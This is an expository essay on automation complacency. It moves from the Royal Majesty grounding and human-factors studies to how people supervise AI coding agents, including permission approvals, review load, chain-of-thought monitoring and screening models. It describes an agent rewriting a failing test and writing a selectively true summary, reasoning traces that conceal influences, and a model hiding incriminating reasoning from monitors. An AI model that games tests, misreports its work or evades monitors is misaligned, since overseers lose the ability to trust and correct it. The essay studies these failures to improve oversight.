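| Depth alarm | It was at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. |
| First buoy of the shipping lane | The chief officer saw a buoy on radar where he expected one. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lane. |
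| Lookouts | They reported unexpected red lights and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. |

The alarm, the chart and the map all depended on the same faulty estimate, so their agreement was not evidence that the estimate was right. The depth alarm and the lookouts did not depend on it. At its usual setting, the depth alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he told the master that he had seen the second buoy when he had not.

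The officers had some reason to rely on the position alarm. When the GPS lost its signal on earlier voyages, the map had usually jumped about and the alarm had sounded. They seem to have learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the receiver. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry. Operators stop watching the main indicator because they expect the backup to alert them, which leaves them unprotected against faults the backup cannot detect.

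### Vigilance and competing tasks

Declining vigilance is the most familiar explanation for a missed signal. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log is a common way to hold their attention, but she points out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The officers of the *Royal Majesty* wrote down numbers in this way every hour.

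Declining vigilance only partly explains that accident. It best explains why an operator misses a faint signal that appears briefly near the end of a long watch. SOL and DR stayed on the screen through every change of watch, so an officer who had just come on duty could have found them with one careful look.

An experiment on flight tasks suggests that competition for attention matters more. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

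After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures if their system's reliability was constant than if it kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. They could therefore see and interpret the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A decline in vigilance over time cannot explain this difference, although 30-minute sessions are too short to rule out such a decline on a four-hour watch.

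Driving studies fit this account fairly well. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that control only their speed and following distance and on cars that also steer. With either kind of automation, drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than those driving manually. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier evidence on where drivers look as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

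### When checking less is rational

People look most often where they expect to find something new, and a reliable machine gives them little reason to look. This can be a good use of limited time. Suppose a GPS receiver fails λ times an hour on average, each check costs k, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs L. If an officer checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the average cost per hour is about

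k/T + λLT/2.

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k/(λL)).

The table gives the results if an hour of unnoticed failure is 50 times as costly as a check.

| | Fails once in 100 hours | Fails once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Average time before the officer notices a failure | 1 hour | 10 hours |
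| Total unnoticed failure in 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |

The more reliable receiver is much safer overall, but each of its failures lasts ten times as long. An investigator of one of these failures will find that the officer had not checked for many hours. The long gap alone does not show complacency, if complacency means checking less often than the machine's reliability and the stakes justify.

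The same reasoning partly explains the flight experiment. People whose system keeps changing in reliability cannot safely settle into a low rate of checking. But a system with constantly low reliability should also be checked often, and the main difference that Parasuraman and colleagues report is between constant and changing reliability.

Rational checking fails against faults that cause harm quickly. A driver who looks up every 20 seconds will see a fault that leads to a crash within 5 seconds in time in only a quarter of cases, even with instant reactions. Operators also have trouble learning how rare a fault is. A fault that occurs once in five years on average has a 55% chance of not appearing in a given three-year period. An officer who has not seen the fault in three years therefore has little evidence about whether to expect it every five years or every fifty.

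The formula is not an excuse for the officers of the *Royal Majesty* either. It assumes that every hour of an undetected fault does equal harm, but half a mile of drift does little harm in the open ocean and can wreck a ship near a shoal. A sensible schedule would have put most of the checks before the ship approached land, when comparing the GPS with the Loran-C would have taken only a moment. The formula also assumes that every check reveals the fault, but the officers looked at the receiver every hour and still missed it.

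### Watching instead of controlling

A person steering a ship has to predict where it will go and then finds out whether the prediction was right, but someone watching an autopilot can skip both steps. The NTSB describes the officers of automated ships as "out of the control loop". Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning that the operator has stopped following the process closely enough to take over well.

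In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions, did varying amounts of the work. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

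Bainbridge's account of industrial plants helps explain why passive watching would have this effect. Experienced operators remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, such as which tank will fill first and what they will do then, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and she reports that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only watched the automation can have seen every reading and still lack this knowledge, so they need time to recover awareness before taking over, as drivers do.

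Automation can also hide information that an active operator would have noticed. Suppose a pump slowly loses power while a controller opens a valve to keep the flow steady. An operator adjusting the valve by hand would notice having to open it further and further, but one who only watched the flow would see a normal reading until the valve was fully open. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to monitor such unusual changes and to fail obviously.

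### Loss of skill

An operator who notices a fault may no longer be able to deal with it. Bainbridge observes that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Lost skill also makes the displays harder to interpret. If the temperature swings after such an operator turns a valve, the cause could be a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment.

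Knowledge fades in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Investigators of the Air France 447 crash also pointed to the copilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude.

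She also argues that the monitoring task may be impossible even for a skilled person. A computer can apply rules faster and to more variables than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. One solution is to make the computer work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

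### Does more automation make failures worse?

These mechanisms suggest that the more work a machine does, the better performance should be in normal operation and the worse it should be when the machine fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this prediction by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage or took over a later stage. A ship's computer that recommends a turn is therefore more automated than one that only calculates which vessels will pass too close.

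Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rank order, measured the trend in each experiment. τ is 1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls every time. The average was 0.51 for performance in normal operation, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload also tended to fall, though not significantly. Harm to situation awareness and to performance after a failure seemed most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

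There is less evidence of harm from more automation than the number of experiments suggests. Only nine of the 18 measured how well people did the task after a failure, and five of those found that performance got worse with more automation. Eleven measured awareness, of which five found a decline, two found an increase and four found no trend. The average decline in awareness barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

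A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the effect, which a designer needs to know. Suppose extra automation cuts accidents in normal operation from 5 to 2 per 1,000 encounters, but raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 60% when the machine fails. Despite this lumberjack effect, the more automated system has fewer accidents in total if the machine fails in fewer than about one encounter in 134.

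It is also unclear how far the effect applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a simulator of a full nuclear control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the data show no effect but argue that the simulation, measures and results do not justify a strong conclusion.

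A study that finds no lumberjack effect is only weak evidence against it unless the study gave operators a chance to depend on the automation, then took away the help they depended on, and included enough people to detect the harm. Anyone who wants to apply results from simple laboratory tasks to a control room also needs evidence that those results hold there.

Jamieson and Skraaning make a more general objection in a response to David Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation. They doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex systems from experiments on simple ones. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that the two differ in kind and not just in degree, and they would rather base design principles on studies of complex work. The warning is reasonable, but it also limits their own result, since findings from a nuclear control room may not apply well to a ship's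 bridge with one officer on watch.

The *Royal Majesty* case shows that experienced professionals can fall out of the loop in real work, but not how often this happens, because investigators study the voyages that go wrong. The trade-offs are plausible and fairly well supported in laboratory tasks, but researchers still disagree about realistic work. Johnson (2025), in a conference paper on human-centred industry, nevertheless describes the trade-offs as clear.

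### Changing the operator's task

If operators miss information because their job is now mainly to monitor the automation, a brighter display may do little to help. Designers can instead leave operators some of the decisions, vary over time how work is divided between people and the automation, or have operators practise handling failures.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a condition in which a computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and both automated conditions produced less tracking error than manual control. The study therefore recommends leaving weapons release to pilots on performance grounds. But faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that pilots would reject a wrongly identified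 target, since a person whose only job is to approve what the computer has found can still approve everything.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored a wider range of arrangements and proposed intermediate levels, in which people and computers share the work, to keep operators involved. The evidence is inconsistent on whether more automation generally reduces awareness and performance after failure. When Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions of the 1995 navigation study by degree of automation, both measures fell as automation increased (τ = −0.84 for each). In the 1999 study, awareness tended to rise with automation (τ = 0.60), and performance after failure was almost unrelated to it (τ = 0.03). The effect of automation may depend more on which parts of the task people keep than on how much of it they keep.

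Staying involved also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during a task. For example, a system could steer while the navigator is busy with traffic, then return control when the traffic clears. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues present this in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* considers alternating control between person and computer for periods of different lengths.

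The flight experiment offers some indirect support for adaptive automation, since people detected more failures when the system's reliability kept changing. But the experiment did not vary whether the person or the machine did the work. Bainbridge warns that making a machine fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Adaptive automation also adds handovers, and at each one the operator needs time to catch up and may be unsure who is in control.

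Bainbridge suggests a simpler arrangement, in which operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would preserve their skill, but how well it helps them catch errors depends on the information they use. An officer on the *Royal Majesty* who steered by hand for 20 minutes while following the map would have kept the ship on the same wrong track. Working out the position from the Loran-C once in each watch would have been far more useful, because the officer would have practised a skill and checked the GPS at the same time.

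Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to practise on the job. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had three weeks of training on board, which covered the bridge equipment and his other duties. He learned by watching colleagues and using the system in routine conditions, so he probably had little experience of its malfunctions. The NTSB recommended formal training for officers when they start and at intervals afterwards.

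Simulators can provide that experience. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults. Teaching them to recognise faults that appear as changes over time requires a moving simulation, and teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a highly realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she also recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems with the available information.

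For a navigator, the exercise could start with an instructor cutting off the simulated GPS signal without warning and timing how long the error goes unnoticed. It should take place during an otherwise ordinary passage, with traffic to watch and reports to write, because people who know a failure is coming will look for it, and the flight experiment suggests they will find it easily if they have nothing else to do. The owner also has to keep paying for such exercises even though the equipment almost never fails. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony of automation that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

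## When an AI agent writes its own report

The letters SOL and DR on the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver were easy to miss, but they always meant the same thing because an engineer had fixed in advance when they would appear. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to search files or run programs. It writes each message as it goes, so what the operator reads depends on which events it includes and how it words them. Its writing is usually fluent, so a wrong account can read as well as a right one. Agents also produce far more text than instruments do, and one person may supervise several of them.

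An agent's messages are harder to score than alarms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A report with nine true sentences and one false one is neither a hit nor a false alarm. Researchers mostly test people on questions with one right answer, or on single commands that are plainly dangerous, so it is less certain that their results apply to the long, mostly accurate reports that agents write in ordinary work.

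### One coding task from start to finish

Software developers are among the people who have supervised AI agents longest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey used agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that dates invoices a day early for customers in Japan. The table shows how the task proceeds.

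| Step | What happens | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer describes the fault in two sentences. | The rule that nobody may alter an invoice after sending it. The developer knows it but does not think to mention it. |
| Actions | The agent reads 40 files, runs 25 commands, and gives up on one repair before settling on another. | Why the first repair failed. The answer is in a log of several thousand lines that nobody opens. |
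| Permission request | The agent asks to run a script on the database "to correct stored dates". | How many invoices the script will change, and whether anyone can undo it. |
| Tests | One automatic test fails because it expects the old date, so the agent rewrites the test. | That the test now checks the agent's own idea of the right date. |
| Summary | The agent writes: "Fixed the time zone error and corrected the stored dates. All tests pass." | The abandoned repair, the rewritten test, and the 12,000 old invoices that now carry a different date. |
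| Approval | The developer reads the summary, skims the new code and approves it. | How much the developer read. The company's records show only a name and a time. |

Every word of the summary is true, yet a hurried reader could easily miss that the agent has altered invoices customers already hold. The developer could find the rewritten test by reading the code changes. The old invoices are a harder case, because the script changed the database and may have left nothing in the code. Wu and colleagues make this distinction between reviewing code and approving actions. They surveyed 203 developers who use agents and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. (The developers were volunteers, so the figure may not hold for the whole profession.)

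The same agent also produces the summary, the explanation and the rewritten test. If it has misunderstood the task, all three will agree, much as the chart, the map and the position alarm did aboard the *Royal Majesty*.

Developers seem to be aware of part of the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking. The interviews help explain how both could be true, because people felt sure of what they could see, such as changed files, and much less sure of what happened out of view. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (the helpers it starts for parts of a job) were doing or what instructions they had.

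### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An agent can explain itself at length, but an influential early study found that explanations often led people to accept an AI's mistakes rather than reject them. In that study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people used each version of the display. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

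On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time, or 88% when the AI's answer came with an explanation. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation instead helped when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could recognise those mistakes without help.

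*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Including an explanation or a confidence level in the display made no significant difference.

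The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well seem to be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

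This finding weighs against having people supervise agents that outperform them, but it does not settle whether supervision is worthwhile. The experiments count every mistake equally, whereas a person who lowers average accuracy by overruling good advice may still prevent the mistake that matters most, such as the changed invoices. The results also vary widely between experiments, and most of the research predates AI agents.

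Later experiments use explanations written by language models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of their participants, who were high school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, four of which were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. The last column below gives d′, estimated here from the group averages.

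| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning had the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as people who saw the arguments for and against, and a slightly higher d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong. The paper concludes that only the arguments for and against improved this ability, which is a sharper contrast than its figures support. People who saw the full reasoning were more willing to agree, so they accepted more of the right answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. This suggests that someone whose job is to catch errors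 would do better with the arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The groups that saw both sides and only the answer differed by about seven judgements, which could easily be chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for showing both sides. When the model's guess was wrong, people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than those who saw none. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a new test.

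*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a result much more favourable to ordinary explanations. People again answered LSAT questions with an AI's help, and an explanation written by a language model helped them both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It raised their agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, their recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%, and their total accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. They still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

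The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Everything needed to answer an LSAT logic question is on the page, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues, however, deliberately chose people who could not check the answer. Research on sources is consistent with this. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the convoy experiment, too, a reason helped when participants could compare it with a commander's message.

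A list of the invoices the script will change is therefore more useful to the shop's developer than an argument that the repair is correct. The developer also cannot easily form a judgement before seeing the advice, because that would mean writing much of the code first.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve them by reflex.

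The approval rate alone does not show how carefully a developer reviews an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99%. A developer who approves 97% rejects 30. A careful but slightly too strict developer could reject all ten dangerous requests among those 30, while a developer who picks the 30 at random would most likely reject none of the dangerous ones. To tell these developers apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

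Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected the request. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This pattern looks like alarm fatigue in hospital staff, and it is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

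A developer can reasonably check requests less often after a run of harmless ones, but 50 is a short run. If reading a request properly takes 10 seconds and approving a dangerous one would destroy eight hours of work, reading each request is worthwhile as long as more than one in 2,880 is dangerous. A developer can learn almost nothing about a rate that low from 50 harmless requests. But at 200 requests a day, reading them all takes over half an hour and repeatedly interrupts other work.

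The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat. Participants worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing most permission requests in its own product with an automatic check.

Developers say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected ones (63.6%). Checking selectively is a sensible use of limited attention if people can recognise the risky requests at a glance. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

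The outcome can still be poor. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit. Some could write standing rules in advance, but they mostly set the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide during the work. These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action separately.

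People examine some requests more critically than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer can compare a plan with what they wanted because it states a purpose and covers the whole job, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty. But users must reject some plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

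Approval rates also don't reflect supervision by people who stop approving individual steps and watch the work instead. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to the trade site The Decoder. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, especially during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting at the right moment can be better supervision than approving every step, but it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, which people do badly when they have other work.

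### More code than people can review

Agents also change how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

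By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. He et al. compare each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimate an increase by a factor of about 1.46, though they call the exact size uncertain.

The company's total pull requests rose further, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

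| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show that reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, even as many more went unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. If the earlier shares apply to those 100, no second person looked at 11 of them, compared with about 99 of the 310, or nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65.

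He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, also stayed roughly flat. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. A revert is better evidence, because it shows that someone found a problem serious enough to undo the change. But developers can revert a change only if they notice the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed in a working program for years. They may also fix a fault without reverting anything. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so a constant share of reverts also means about three times as many reverts.

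The flat figures have several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may catch as many serious faults as people did, human reviewers may never have caught many of them, or the new faults may not have been discovered yet. To find out which, researchers could plant known errors in pull requests and count how many AI and human reviewers each catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. An approval without a comment, like an approved permission request, is ambiguous because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to criticise.

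This company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical, but open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was lower for those with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before they had such tools, so their working habits explain part of the difference.

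People can spend more time reviewing an agent's work without checking it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. It also cites evidence that people often spend a review steering the agent instead of inspecting its code independently.

### Supervising several agents

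A developer whose agent works alone for twenty minutes can use that time to start a second one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how supervising two systems at once affects situation awareness in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, though they used simulated vehicle and ship systems instead of language models. One system recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a search, and the other kept a vessel in position. Twelve students supervised either one system at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks.

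Average situation awareness fell from 24.96 to 16.63 when students supervised two systems at once. It was lower when the two systems were of different types (15.08) than when they were of the same type (18.17). Workload rose, and students felt further out of the loop.

However, the students rated their own awareness with SART, which subtracts the demands of the task from the attention and understanding a person reports. Supervising two systems is more demanding, so the score could fall even if the students knew just as much. The reported results also don't include the students' accuracy. The experiment shows that people feel less aware when they supervise two systems, but not how much more they miss.

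In a second experiment, 22 students supervised the same kinds of systems, and some displays also showed how the system had reached its result. The fuller displays raised self-rated awareness from about 17.5 to 22.6. Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy this time, and it rose from about 75% to 82%. So better information can offset some of the burden, at least when it is a short calculation. Several agents that each write pages of reasoning would give the operator more to read in the same time.

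### Is the written reasoning a faithful account?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. It is faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. A faithful trace of bad reasoning is very useful to a supervisor, but a sound argument that had no influence on the answer is misleading.

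Suppose a model would answer C to a chemistry exam question, but chooses B when told in a note that a professor favours B. Its reasoning trace derives B from chemistry without mentioning the note, so a reader cannot tell that the note changed the answer. Palod and colleagues report that Chen, Benton and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models are not always faithful to their traces. They also cite other work that found only a loose link between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is.

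Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand this. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the arguments for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which at least came from the model that produced the answer. An explanation can be satisfying because it leaves out hesitations and false starts.

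Reasoning traces can be useful even though they are sometimes unfaithful. A model may need to write down the steps of a long task to complete it, and those steps can reveal a misunderstanding or a forbidden shortcut. AI companies therefore monitor the traces for signs of misconduct. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that its reasoning lets an observer see what it is doing. OpenAI researchers and others called this monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper described by Gizmodo.

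Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less valuable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT‑6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and had treated this as a reason for confidence in monitoring.

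OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, even if Astra is harder to check.

The change mainly affects how much an innocent-looking trace should reassure a human reader. Suppose an agent does something unauthorised in 1% of its tasks. If the trace reveals this nine times out of ten, an innocent-looking trace lowers the chance of misconduct to about 0.1%. If it reveals it only half the time, the chance is still about 0.5%. In both cases, an explicit mention of a forbidden step is still strong evidence of misconduct. A reader should therefore act on bad signs in the reasoning, but still check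 the files and the database when the reasoning looks clean.

Most users do not see the trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what appears to be a summary of it. The model can therefore leave something out when it writes the trace, and the software that shortens the trace can leave out more.

### Summaries and second models

Nobody can read everything that several agents produce, so people need a shorter version. The agent can summarise its own work, or a second model can read the log and pass on only what seems important. A good summary of the invoice task would begin with the 12,000 changed invoices and help the developer far more than the full log.

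The developer cannot judge from the summary alone whether it is good. A reader can check a false statement but may not notice an omission. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a summary of the reasoning were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw all of it, although the groups were too small to be sure. The agent's description of its work may also affect the code review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that linked agents' descriptions of their changes to how much reviewers engage and whether they merge the code. Relying on the description is reasonable if good descriptions accompany good code, but a reviewer who has read only the description cannot know whether they do.

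A second model can also screen the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this the default for many Claude Code users through a setting called auto mode. The second model lets routine actions proceed and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. Anthropic gave this model the same dangerous commands it had given its 1,053 testers. The breakdown below is derived from the published totals.

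| | Second model blocked it | Second model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The second model caught 89% of the commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. On these figures, the model is the better choice if only one can be used. Adding the testers would help little, since they caught only six commands that the model missed.

The testers also did worst on the dangerous commands that the model missed. They rejected only six of those 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both people and models to recognize. A second model built on the same kind of system as the agent could share even more of the agent's blind spots, so two approvals may be much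 weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Screening can still make the remaining human decisions easier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the second model stops nine of them along with 1% of the safe ones. If it refers everything it stops to the developer, the developer sees about 109 requests, which is few enough to read properly, and one in twelve is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The benefit depends on the assumed 1%, however. If the second model stopped 10% of the safe requests, the developer would see about 1,000 requests, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be dangerous.

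The tenth dangerous request goes ahead without anyone seeing it. If the screening model works well for months, developers will come to treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did with their position alarm. They will also depend on whoever decided what the model should stop. An instruction to look for destructive commands might not cover a script that corrects 12,000 invoices.

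Testing can reveal some of these gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks against Anthropic's screening model, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The share of attacks the model missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Anthropic had never seen. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, these figures are not an error rate for ordinary work. But the model still missed some attacks, so people need to supervise it by examining a sample of what it lets through.

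Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, the developer at the shop needs to know before the script runs that it will change invoices customers have already received. If the agent and the second model both treat the script as routine, the developer may never be asked to approve it.

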